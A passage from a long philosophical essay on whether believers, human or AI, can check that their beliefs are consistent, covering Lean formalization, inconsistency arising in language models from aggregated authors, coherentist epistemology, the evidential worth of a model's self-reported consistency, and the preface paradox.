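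*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes how Axiom repeated the exercise in November for a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. In both cases, the kernel checked the new Lean text, not the original pages, and the two can differ substantially. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared another AI-written proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, with the papers it drew on and found that some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, because its final statement is the right one, but the check doesn't automatically extend to everything in the papers.

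Everyday statements are much harder to rewrite in this way. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), by Peter Hase, Thomas Hofweber and others, gives the example of "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which one dataset labels as true. The phrase may or may not include someone who has $20 left after paying for essentials, or someone who spends what is left on holidays. A translator would have to choose a meaning that the original writer may never have considered. Even mathematical prose is ambiguous, and *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, shows that resolving its ambiguities is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case.

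Everyday beliefs also lack a small set of axioms from which they all follow. "Lúcio Costa was born in 1902" is easy to write in Lean, but the axioms of mathematics don't imply it, so someone would have to add it as an assumption, along with nearly every other fact in the encyclopedia. Lean could check what follows from these millions of assumptions, but this would not show that they are consistent. The tester would still have to search for contradictions, with no guarantee that the search would finish.

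### How consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

A model could contradict itself about Costa's age by repeating one article in one conversation and the other article in the next. But removing such contradictions from the training text might not make the model consistent. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) describes how a model can become inconsistent even if every author it learns from is consistent.

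Suppose three authors rank Ann, Ben and Cal from tallest to shortest. The first writes Ann, Ben, Cal; the second writes Ben, Cal, Ann; and the third writes Cal, Ann, Ben. Each ranking is consistent, but two authors put Ann above Ben, two put Ben above Cal, and two put Cal above Ann. A model that adopts the majority view on each question will therefore hold that Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cal and Cal is taller than Ann, which is impossible. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma, and it also affects committees that vote on related questions one at a time. In 2021 Betz and Richardson found a similar cycle in XLM-RoBERTa, an early language model, which placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw.

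That cycle could have had other causes, so Betz and Richardson built a simulation in which they controlled all the training text. They created 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 artificial authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some or all of 200 items, which can be thought of as tennis players ranked by height, and wrote short texts comparing them in a simple artificial language. The researchers trained a separate small model from scratch on about 100,000 texts from each group. To measure a model's degree of belief, they hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave to each.

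Where most authors had expressed a view, the models' degrees of belief usually differed from the authors' vote shares by only about 10 to 15 percentage points. Some models violated the rules of ranking in up to one in five of the three-statement groups tested. Models also tended to be more inconsistent when their authors' combined votes were more inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that the models became inconsistent by combining the authors' views one sentence at a time. This probably explains part of the inconsistency, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models. The models also gave fairly confident answers to questions on which no author had expressed a view, and these answers might have contradicted one another for other reasons.

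Whether vote shares are inconsistent also depends on how one reads them. Betz and Richardson count a violation if three statements can't all be true and their two lowest degrees of belief add up to more than 1. The three majority views about Ann, Ben and Cal each have a degree of belief of 2/3, so they fail this test. Yet these degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. If someone picks one of the three authors at random, there is a 2/3 chance that the author puts Ann above Ben, and the same is true of the other two comparisons.

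These probabilities are coherent, but a model that turns them into plain answers can still contradict itself. If it always gives the more probable answer, it will assert the whole cycle every time. If it draws each answer at random from these probabilities in a separate conversation, it will assert this cycle with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³, or 1/27. It will therefore contradict itself one time in three.

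Betz and Richardson propose training the model further on its own writing. This resembles what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person repeatedly adjusts beliefs that don't fit together. In each of 600 rounds, the model starts from sentences it strongly believes and continues the text. Because its original training texts often contain short arguments, such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C", the model also tends to draw conclusions in what it writes. It gives some of these conclusions a low probability. Training on them moves its degrees of belief towards what its other beliefs imply.

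In models trained on groups of 15 authors who disagreed widely and left many comparisons unstated, this reduced violations from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement, so the gain didn't come from extra training alone. The models' degrees of belief grew more definite after an initial drop, so the models didn't become consistent just by moving every belief to 50%. But the simulation has no fact about who is taller, so it can't test whether the beliefs became more accurate. A model that removes the cycle by giving up one of its three beliefs could give up a true one.

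A follow-up paper, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), tested similar models against the rules of probability as well as logic. Models trained on consistent texts still failed to satisfy both, and self-training again improved them. The artificial language only has sentences that compare two items, with no "and", "or" or "all". Betz and Richardson say they don't know how much of the inconsistency in ordinary language models comes from combining authors' views, or whether self-training would also improve those models.

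### Whether a model should be consistent at all

Inconsistency may not be a defect in a language model, since a model that accurately reproduces inconsistent text is arguably doing what it was trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues take this objection seriously. They argue that people should have consistent beliefs because people are trying to represent the world, which contains no contradictions. Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting text, and text does contain contradictions. Demanding consistency from such a model would mean asking it to do worse at the task its developer set.

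Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being "arational". A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail to meet the standards of rationality, while a toaster is arational because those standards don't apply to it. In their view, models that have only been through pre-training are generally closer to being arational. Such a model might contain a detailed representation of the world, but a false representation would serve the model's purpose better if it predicted the text better. A false belief, by contrast, is defective even if it is useful. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these models generally have no beliefs in the strict sense, though the models can still produce stated beliefs.

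Post-training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states can acquire the function of representing the world correctly. Consistency then becomes a requirement, because an inconsistent set of beliefs must include at least one that is false. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to the world through a camera could have a similar effect, as could training it on text selected for its truth, but not on text that merely happened to be true.

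They extend the argument to probabilities using a result the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.6, as in the earlier example. One way to measure its error is to square the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and add the squares. The error is 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37 if it rains and 0.9² + 0.4² = 0.97 if it doesn't. Lowering both probabilities by 0.25, to 0.65 and 0.35, makes them add up to 1 and reduces the error to 0.245 if it rains and 0.845 if it doesn't. Joyce showed that probabilities can be made more accurate in every outcome if and only if they break the rules of probability. If a model aims at accuracy, its probabilities should therefore be coherent, even before the weather is known.

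The weak point in Hofweber and colleagues' argument is the claim that post-training makes a model aim at truth. As they acknowledge, human raters can only reward answers they believe to be true. Raters may also disagree, and rewarding the majority view on each question could then recreate the cycle about Ann, Ben and Cal. This doesn't refute the argument, since a process can aim at truth and still make mistakes, but training for truthfulness may itself introduce contradictions.

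It is also hard to tell from a model's answers which standard it is failing to meet, because a typical chatbot has been through both kinds of training. If it contradicts itself, the cause may be a lapse in rationality or successful learning from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training models on artificial text whose inconsistency researchers can measure.

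*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* describes a small model trained from scratch on 204 million tokens of text about an imaginary world, which deliberately included some conflicting statements. The model memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 facts behind the text. It also learned to reproduce sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", but apparently not what those words mean. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and the model's error score on this test was 0.22, where 0 would be perfect.

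Hofweber and colleagues interpret the experiment fairly favourably, saying that the model's probabilities seem to track the degree of incoherence in its training text. But a model that hasn't learned what "not" means will give incoherent answers about negations even if its training text is consistent. The researchers expect that a larger model might do better. Their model also was not trained to be truthful, so the experiment could not show whether such training makes a model more consistent.

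## Whether a believer can see that its beliefs cohere

A believer that ought to be consistent may be unable to tell whether it is. Philosophers took up this problem in the 1980s because some of them held that an ordinary belief is justified only if the believer can tell that its beliefs are consistent.

Philosophers wanted to know what separates a justified belief from a lucky guess. On the traditional view, a few beliefs, such as "I am in pain", need no justification and justify all the others. Coherentists think beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three beliefs about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. None of these follows from the other two, but each makes the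 others more likely.

Laurence BonJour set out one of the most detailed theories of this kind in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He required that believers be able to recognise the coherence for themselves, or in his words that it be "cognitively accessible to the believer himself" (quoted in Hauptli 2013, *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*). In one of his examples, Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational, because Norman has no reason to trust it. Coherence that a believer could not detect would be like Norman's clairvoyance, making a belief likely to be true without giving the believer a reason to hold it. Keith Lehrer, the other leading coherentist of the period, also held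 that a believer needs this kind of access. He argued that a woman who thinks she sees a tree must be able to use other things she accepts to answer a critic who suggests that she is hallucinating.

### The argument against access

The case against BonJour and Lehrer can be put in five steps:

1. A belief is justified only if the believer can recognise that it coheres with their other beliefs.
2. To recognise this, the believer must know what all those beliefs are.
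3. The believer must also check whether they cohere.
4. No believer can do either of these things for all their beliefs.
5. So no believer can recognise that their beliefs cohere.

If this is right, BonJour's theory implies that nobody has any justified beliefs about the world. But the conclusion that believers can't see whether their beliefs cohere doesn't depend on his theory. Someone who rejects the theory still has to explain how a believer could list all of its beliefs and check them.

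Cherniak's calculation showed that a person using truth tables could not check even the consistency of their beliefs, and BonJour's notion of coherence includes much more than consistency. In his account, a set of beliefs is more coherent if its members support one another in many strong ways. It is less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts, leaves anomalies unexplained, or includes both a claim and the belief that this claim is extremely improbable. BonJour doesn't explain how to combine these criteria, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If one account of the robbery has more supporting connections and another leaves fewer facts unexplained, his theory does not determine which is more coherent. Even a believer with a complete list of its beliefs and unlimited time would therefore have no way to score their coherence.

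### BonJour's doxastic presumption

BonJour admitted that "no actual believer possesses an explicit grasp of his overall belief system", which was a serious problem for him. Suppose Ann wants to justify her belief that it rained last night by showing that it coheres with the rest of what she believes. She first needs beliefs about her own beliefs, such as that she believes it rained and that she believes the pavement is wet. Those beliefs could be wrong, so they need justification too. If she tries to justify them by their coherence with her other beliefs, she must already know what her other beliefs are. If they are justified without coherence, then some beliefs need no support from others, as BonJour's opponents maintained.

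BonJour responded with the doxastic presumption ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Anyone who asks whether their beliefs are justified already has some picture of what those beliefs are, and BonJour presumes, without offering a justification, that this picture is approximately correct. Alvin Plantinga concludes in *BonJourian Coherentism* that BonJour's project shows only that if someone's picture of their beliefs is roughly right, they have an argument that those beliefs are likely to be true.

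Critics thought this gave up too much. Hauptli quotes Michael Williams's objection that someone who demands accessible reasons can't let justification come from a brute assumption. He also quotes Robert Fogelin's verdict that BonJour "has given away the store, yet continues advertising goods for sale". BonJour replied to a similar objection that every theory of knowledge needs some background assumptions. Paul Moser answered in *How Not to Be a Coherentist* that such assumptions are acceptable if their justification doesn't depend on other beliefs. A coherentist can't claim that beliefs about one's own beliefs are justified in this way.

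BonJour's reply is somewhat persuasive, since people can't examine their beliefs without some idea of what they are. But the presumption, if granted, establishes only which beliefs a person holds. As Hauptli notes, the believer would also have to presume that those beliefs cohere, which is what they wanted to find out.

An approximately correct list is also not enough to check consistency, because a single missing belief can hide a contradiction. If Ann held the 26 beliefs in the age cycle and left one off her list, the list would be consistent but her beliefs would not. If she had 10,000 beliefs and listed 99% of them, she could check every pair on her list and still miss about a million pairs that included an unlisted belief. An approximately correct list might be enough to judge how well most of her beliefs support one another, because that is a matter of degree.

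### Kornblith's objection and Frege's axioms

Hilary Kornblith argued in *The Unattainability of Coherence* (1989) that neither a person nor any process in their head can determine whether a new belief coheres with all their old ones. He therefore held that people cannot meet either of two requirements proposed by coherentists. Some coherentists require a person to hold a belief because they recognise that it coheres with their others. Others require only that the mental processes that produce beliefs respond to coherence, which could keep a person's beliefs coherent without their being aware of it.

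An unconscious process would face the same problem as a conscious one, because the truth table would have just as many rows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from Cherniak's calculation that a mechanism that formed or kept beliefs because they cohered would have to be far more powerful than any that people have. A more efficient method might do better on some sets of beliefs, but nobody has shown that the brain has one that works on all the beliefs of a typical adult.

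Kornblith's conclusion is convincing if "sensitive to coherence" means responding to the coherence of the whole set of beliefs. But it does not rule out a process that compares a new belief with the few old ones that come to mind. Such a process would remove some contradictions and leave others. The psychological evidence described below suggests that people have something like it.

Kornblith also discussed the logician Gottlob Frege, who in 1893 published a handful of axioms from which he hoped to derive arithmetic. They imply that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the condition "is not a member of itself". The axioms imply that there is a set of all the sets that meet this condition, which leads to a contradiction. If that set is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it is not a member. If it isn't a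 member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is one.

Frege had good reasons for believing each of his axioms, so his beliefs were plausibly justified even though they were inconsistent. If they were justified, then justification doesn't require consistency.

The case also shows that knowing exactly what one believes may not be enough to see whether it is consistent. Frege had written down the relevant beliefs, far fewer than 138, in a precise notation and worked on them for years. He still did not find the contradiction, though he could easily verify it once Russell pointed it out. Plantinga concludes that even trying as hard as possible does not guarantee consistency. He suggests that the most people can do is avoid impossibilities that are obvious or would become obvious after some reflection.

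### Asking less of the believer

Coherentists can respond by dropping the demand for access, so that beliefs might be justified if they cohere, whether or not the believer can verify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this avoids the original objection but leaves two difficulties. First, people still wouldn't hold their beliefs because those beliefs cohere, since no mechanism could arrange that. Second, people seem able to show that many of their beliefs are justified, which they often couldn't do if it required demonstrating coherence. Kornblith, in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, has since gone further, arguing that justification has no deep connection with reflection. Coherentists who respond this way concede that believers can't see whether their beliefs cohere.

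BonJour instead gave up the view that logical consistency is essential to coherence. In 1989 he replied to the Frege case and to the preface paradox, in which an author expects some error in a carefully checked book. He agreed that the inconsistent beliefs in both were justified, and he called logical consistency overrated. On this view, people could recognise that their beliefs cohere without first ruling out every contradiction, but they would still need to survey how those beliefs support one another. The change would not help anyone find out whether the beliefs are consistent.

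Other coherentists kept the consistency requirement but applied it more narrowly. Kvanvig, in *Coherentism and Justified Inconsistent Beliefs*, thinks inconsistent beliefs can be justified in the everyday sense that the evidence favours them, but not in the stronger sense needed for knowledge. Roche, in *Coherentism and inconsistency*, imagines a person who accepts a mathematical falsehood just because the sentence stating it has thirteen words. This person's beliefs are inconsistent, but it would be strange if that made their belief "That cat is black" unjustified when the cat is in plain view. Roche therefore suggests a belief has to cohere only with the beliefs relevant to it, those that change its probability alone or together with others.

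Roche's proposal might make checking easier by letting a person wondering about the cat ignore mathematics, but the person would first have to find the relevant beliefs, and some are relevant only in combination. In the circle of voters described earlier, suppose each person votes yes or no at random. Learning whether one pair of neighbours voted the same way reveals nothing about any other pair, but learning it for all the pairs except one settles the last. Someone who tested beliefs for relevance one at a time would dismiss them all. The proposal may still be right about what justification requires, since relevant beliefs can cohere without anyone identifying them, but it doesn't give the believer a way to identify them.

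### Minimal rationality

Ordinary people can avoid some contradictions without examining everything they believe, and for most purposes that may be enough. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argued that philosophers had been describing believers with impossibly good memories. Under his standard of minimal rationality, a person need only draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from their beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies.

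His reason comes from the psychology of memory. Long-term memory holds a vast number of beliefs, but a person can compare them only in short-term memory, which holds about six items, each for less than half a minute unless the person keeps repeating it. Someone with 10,000 beliefs who compared a new pair every second, without sleeping, would need about 19 months to compare them all. Comparing every group of three at the same rate would take more than 5,000 years.

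Long-term memory is also divided into something like files, and people search only the ones that seem relevant. Cherniak's example is a man who knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, but who holds the match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He is looking for a source of light, so he never consults what he knows about fires. Experts also fail to connect what they know. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould left clear spots in dishes of bacteria, and that a clear spot meant the bacteria weren't growing there. But they did not consider that the mould might be releasing something that harmed bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under microbiological theory.

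These are failures to draw a conclusion, but the same gaps can also lead to contradictions. Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* describes Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but hasn't connected the two facts. When someone asks about Wednesday evening, he finds his diary empty and concludes that he is free. His beliefs are now inconsistent, although he hasn't been unusually careless.

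Minimal rationality is hard to define because a theory has to separate the obvious consequences of a belief from the remote ones. Hoek shows that two assumptions are enough to erase this distinction. The first is that believing a conjunction involves believing each part. Someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped, for example, surely believes that tigers are striped. The second, which many theories make, is that two statements express the same belief if they are true in exactly the same situations. Suppose Joe believes that a box contains 13 cartons of 12 eggs. That statement is true in exactly the same situations as "the box contains 13 cartons of 12 eggs, and it contains 156 eggs". By the two assumptions, Joe already believes that there are 156 eggs, even if he has never done the multiplication. The same reasoning works for any consequence, however remote, so a theory that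 makes both assumptions treats ordinary people as perfect reasoners.

Hoek's solution is to treat each belief as an answer to a particular question. "How many cartons are there?" and "How many eggs are there?" are different questions, so Joe can answer the first without answering the second. Beliefs are connected when their questions share a theme, so they are linked indirectly in a web rather than kept in separate compartments. People miss conclusions because they lack the concepts for a question, find it too big to handle, or don't think to ask it. On this view, "Are all my beliefs consistent?" would be about as big as a question can get, because answering it means considering all of one's other answers together.

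On both accounts, people can achieve a modest kind of consistency. A person can think about Wednesday, recall the party and the diary, and see that they conflict. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that it is generally better to work with inconsistent beliefs than to force the whole system to be consistent. This seems reasonable for people with limited time. But someone who has made their beliefs about Wednesday consistent still doesn't know whether the rest of their beliefs are.

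### Looking at the world instead of the mind

People can often report a single belief without searching their memory for it. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans considered the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" A person answers it by considering the same things, such as armies and treaties, that they would consider if asked "Will there be a third world war?" Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency" because people look through the question about their own mind to a question about the world.

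Alex Byrne turned the idea into a rule in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018): if *p*, believe that you believe *p*. A person can follow this rule only when they judge that *p* is true, and anyone who judges that *p* is true believes it. The rule therefore doesn't lead people to claim belief in the many truths they have never heard of, and the self-report it produces is correct even when *p* is false. Someone who wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia can use the rule to report accurately that they believe it.

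The method offers no comparable shortcut for consistency. A person can answer "Do I believe *p*?" by considering *p* itself. To answer "Are all my beliefs consistent?" in the same way, they would need a complete list of their beliefs and would have to check whether all of them could be true together. Byrne's rule doesn't provide the list, because it applies only to a statement already under consideration, and it doesn't help with the check.

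Judging beliefs one at a time does not show whether they are consistent, because consistent and inconsistent believers can both conclude in this way that their beliefs are consistent. A person could judge each of their beliefs true and reason that, since true statements never contradict one another, their beliefs must be consistent. Joe would judge it true that the party is on Wednesday, that he has to go, and, with his diary open, that he is free that evening. As long as he never considered these beliefs together, he would conclude that his inconsistent beliefs were consistent.

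Looking at the world can even create a contradiction. If someone asks Joe "Do you believe you're free on Wednesday?", he may check his diary and answer "yes". His report is accurate because he now believes he is free, but forming that belief made his beliefs inconsistent.

### When people bring conflicting beliefs together

Contradictions like Joe's are hard to demonstrate because someone who gives incompatible answers may be guessing, may have changed their mind, or may have understood the questions differently. *Do Whales Have Hair?* (Sommer and Lombrozo, 2025) describes two experiments at Princeton University that aimed to rule out these explanations.

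In the first, 500 American adults each answered three related general-knowledge questions. One set was "Do whales have hair?", "Are whales mammals?" and "Do all mammals have hair?" Someone who answers "no", "yes" and "yes" has contradicted themselves. Half of the conditions used this order, so people answered the question about whale hair before being reminded of the general rule. The others reversed the order, so people had just thought about mammals when they reached that question. Everyone could answer "I don't know", which reduced guessing, and the researchers never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent.

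When the order of the questions hid the connection, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% when the order made it clear. The questions were the same and the task took only about three minutes, so new information can't explain the gap. It seems to depend on which beliefs people had in mind when they answered.

The participants then saw all three questions and their answers together and could choose to change any of them. Those whose answers were inconsistent had about seven times the odds of wanting a change. Of the 83 people who chose to revise, about 70% picked an answer that was responsible for an inconsistency. The researchers didn't ask what the new answer would be, so they couldn't tell whether the revised answers were consistent.

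Some of these people might have reinterpreted a question. The second experiment, with 274 participants, therefore added questions designed to prompt reinterpretation, such as "Do all ducks lay eggs?" followed by "Do male ducks lay eggs?" A person who answers "yes" and then "no" has probably taken the first question to be about kinds of duck. Sommer and Lombrozo asked people whether the fault lay with their answers or with their interpretation of the questions. Among those who were inconsistent on the ambiguous questions, 8% blamed their answers, compared with 42% of those who were inconsistent on the ordinary questions.

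On the ordinary questions, 21.9% of participants gave inconsistent answers, close to the earlier result. More than half of these people still blamed their interpretation, so 21.9% is probably too high as an estimate of real contradictions. The researchers' most cautious figure is 8% of all participants, or about 22 people, which counts only those who gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them and blamed the answers themselves. That figure may be too low, since a person might blame a question to avoid admitting a mistake, so the true rate for these questions probably lies between the two.

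Neither figure measures how common contradictions are among people's beliefs, because the researchers chose questions likely to expose them. Some participants may also have had no belief about whale hair until they were asked. The experiments do show that people can hold conflicting beliefs about dull subjects in which they have no stake, so wishful thinking and political loyalty can't be the only causes of such conflicts. They also show that people usually want to remove a conflict once they see it.

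The three whale questions also complicate the idea that contradictions survive because people keep beliefs in separate files. All three are about mammals and would presumably belong in the same file, so a person can't assume that their beliefs agree just because they are about the same topic. Sommer and Lombrozo suggest that inconsistency is normal and needs no special explanation. People make their beliefs consistent when they happen to come to mind together, and most combinations never do.

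### Human limits and the limits of any finite believer

Some of these obstacles are specific to humans. A believer that could consider 10,000 beliefs at once would notice the conflict between the party and the diary without having to compare pairs for 19 months. One that kept a written record of everything it accepted could consult the record instead of relying on BonJour's presumption. People already overcome some of their limits by writing things down and asking others to look for mistakes.

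Any believer, human or not, must consider the whole set of its beliefs to see that they cohere, because a single missing belief can hide a contradiction. Even a believer with an excellent memory may be unable to list them all. Anyone who can add, for example, is disposed to accept endlessly many sums, most of which they have never considered. To check these beliefs, they would have to examine the rules that produce them instead of going through the beliefs one by one.

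The limits on checking described earlier apply to every finite believer, but some sets of beliefs can still be checked, and believers with greater speed and memory could check much larger sets than people can. The claim that no believer can check all its beliefs is very plausible for human adults with their present beliefs, but it is too strong as a general truth. For finite believers in general, the mathematics supports only the weaker claim that none has a method guaranteed to work whatever it believes.

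A believer that knew enough about where its beliefs came from might also be able to tell that they are consistent without comparing them. Suppose someone's only beliefs about an imaginary island are the distances between its villages, all measured exactly on one flat map. The arrangement of villages on the map makes all of these beliefs true, so the person can know they are consistent. Human beliefs come from many people, books and half-remembered experiences rather than from a single source like this map.

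## How much a claim of one's own consistency is worth as evidence

A person or model that has never checked whether its beliefs are consistent can still claim that they are, and may be right. Others might learn something from the claim, as a doctor learns something from a patient who reports feeling well without having had a blood test. How much they learn depends on how often people or models with inconsistent beliefs make the same claim.

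Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose 10% of a large group of AI systems are consistent, and someone asks each system whether its beliefs are consistent. Of the consistent systems 95% answer "yes", and so do 90% of the inconsistent ones. The probability that a system is consistent, given that it answered "yes", is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905,

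or about 10.5%. The answer has raised the probability by half a percentage point. A "no" would be more informative. Only 5% of the consistent systems and 10% of the inconsistent ones give that answer, so it would cut the probability roughly in half, to 5.3%.

These percentages are invented, but there are reasons to expect consistent and inconsistent systems to answer alike. Joe, who forgot the birthday party, would have called his beliefs consistent, just as a consistent person would. A language model may only be repeating descriptions of assistants in its training text. For a "yes" to raise the probability of consistency from 10% to 50%, consistent systems would have to answer "yes" nine times as often as inconsistent ones.

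Asking a model again whether its beliefs are consistent adds little evidence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that if several unreliable witnesses independently reported that Nancy was at a party, their agreement would make it highly probable that she was there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later proofs that their agreement adds nothing if each witness would have been just as likely to report this had she stayed at home. In the example above, ten independent "yes" answers would raise the probability from 10% to 16%. Ten answers from one model are unlikely to be independent, and if the model always answers "yes", the last nine add nothing.

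The starting figure of 10% may also be too high for a chatbot that will state beliefs on any topic. If only one system in a thousand were consistent, and only 1% of the inconsistent ones answered "yes", a system that answered "yes" would still have less than a 10% chance of being consistent.

### The preface paradox

Being careful can make a person's beliefs inconsistent. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in their new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in the new one is false. Makinson's real example is a 1952 mathematics textbook by R. L. Wilder, who thanks his colleagues in the preface and absolves them of the book's errors.

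Suppose a book makes 1,000 independent claims and its author is 99% confident of each. If the author is well calibrated, so that about 99% of the claims they hold with this confidence are true, then about ten claims in the book are false. The chance that all 1,000 are true is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, so the author should be more than 99.99% confident that at least one is false. That is more confidence than they have in any single claim, so if 99% is enough to assert something, they should assert this too. But the 1,000 claims and the statement "at least one of these is false" cannot all be true.

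The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. Suppose instead that they come in 100 groups of ten, and that the claims in each group are either all true or all false, perhaps because they rest on the same document. The author should still expect about ten false claims. But the chance that the whole book is correct rises to 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the author no longer has good enough grounds to assert that it contains an error.

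Admitting that some claims are false is different from admitting that they contradict each other. If each of the 1,000 claims gives the height of a different mountain, ten of them can be wrong without any contradiction. The 0.004% is the chance that all the claims are true. The chance that they are consistent is at least that high, and for the mountain heights it is 100%.

This makes even an honest "no" hard to interpret. The mountain book author's beliefs are consistent unless the admission in the preface counts as one of them. Another author might have given two different heights for the same mountain. Both could truthfully answer "no, my beliefs can't all be true", but only the second has made a mistake that a reader could find by comparing pages.

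### Whether the author should give something up

Makinson's own solution was that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He accepted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that the author would have to change some of these beliefs to have a rational set, but he didn't suggest which ones.

John Pollock thought that justified beliefs must be consistent, because an inconsistent set implies every statement. Suppose someone accepts both "the train arrives at 8" and "the train does not arrive at 8". The first implies that either the train arrives at 8 or the Moon is cheese. The second rules out the train arriving at 8, so it follows that the Moon is cheese. If people are justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from justified beliefs, a person with justified but inconsistent beliefs could justify believing anything.

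The usual reply is that the risk of error grows as a deduction uses more uncertain premises. Each claim in the author's book has a 99% chance of being true, but any 69 of them have slightly less than a 50% chance of all being true. To reach the contradiction, the author would have to combine all 1,000 claims with the preface, and that combination has no chance of being true. Makinson (2012) also concluded in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* that combining uncertain conclusions is unreliable. An author can accept this and still trust short deductions from a few well-supported claims.

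Pollock wanted to keep the author's claims and reject the preface's statement that the book contains an error. In *The Paradox of the Preface* (Pollock, 1986), he compares the author to a gambler who tosses a fair coin six times. Before the first toss, the chance of at least one tail is 63/64. If the first five tosses land heads, the gambler should stop relying on that figure, because the chance of a tail is now 1/2. In the same way, if 999 of the author's claims are true, the chance of an error in the book is the chance that the one remaining claim is false, which is 1% or less. Pollock concludes that the author may believe the whole book is true.

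The comparison is weak in one respect, because the gambler has seen the five heads, while the author only thinks each of the 999 claims is very likely true. Pollock recognises this and tries to answer it with the general principle that a reason to distrust an argument takes precedence over a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. In his example, a warning light turns white when green gas fills a room. The gas makes the white light look green through the window, but a camera right in front of it shows white. An observer should trust the camera, since a white light means there is gas, and the gas explains why the view through the window is misleading. This is persuasive for the light, but the author's claims don't explain why this book should escape the mistakes that other careful authors make, and someone who followed Pollock's advice would be right about one such book in 23,000.

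Kvanvig objects that Pollock leaves too little room for humility. On Pollock's view, an author may believe that books of this kind usually contain errors, but not conclude that their own book does. Even an arrogant author could believe that other people's books usually contain errors.

Richard Foley argued in 1979 that inconsistent beliefs can be justified, and Kvanvig describes his argument using a lottery. The holder of one ticket in a very large lottery has excellent evidence that it will lose. They have equally good evidence that each of the other tickets will lose, but they know that one will win. Foley concludes that all these beliefs are justified, although they can't all be true. Pollock answers that the beliefs about individual tickets defeat one another, so nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose.

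Kvanvig accepts Foley's conclusion only for the everyday sense of "justified". In his view, knowing something means having investigated it well enough to stop. For example, it would be bizarre for a university's athletic director to announce that an inquiry has shown every charge against the basketball team to be false but will continue. A lottery player still has good reason to check the winning number, so doesn't know that the ticket lost. Likewise, authors shouldn't claim to know that errors remain in their books. Kvanvig admits that he hasn't explained which of an author's other claims count as knowledge.

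Smith, in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?*, finds the preface case unconvincing. A reviewer who can't point to any errors in a book shouldn't write that it contains some just because it is long and ambitious. Smith thinks the same applies to the book's author, who should write only that errors are likely. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, also denies that authors who say their own books contain errors have inconsistent beliefs.

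But Smith accepts another case. Anita confidently answers 100 quiz questions, and the quizmaster tells her that exactly one answer is wrong. She could give up all 100 beliefs, which would be an overreaction, or drop a few arbitrarily. Smith thinks it is at least as reasonable for her to keep them all and tolerate the inconsistency. This case is stronger than the preface because the quizmaster tells Anita about the error, whereas otherwise she would have to infer it from the record of other quizzes. If all her answers are equally well supported, each still has a 99% chance of being right.

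Anita and the author can both avoid the inconsistency by stating probabilities. Someone can coherently give each of 1,000 independent claims a probability of 0.99 and give "at least one is false" a probability of 0.99996. The conflict appears only when they turn every high probability into a flat assertion. A language model that gives plain answers to thousands of questions, and also admits that it makes mistakes, is therefore likely to have inconsistent stated beliefs even if its probabilities are faultless. Asking only for probabilities would remove this source of inconsistency but wouldn't make it easier to check for others. Flat assertions are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1, so checking probabilities for coherence is at least as hard in general as checking statements for contradictions.

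### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

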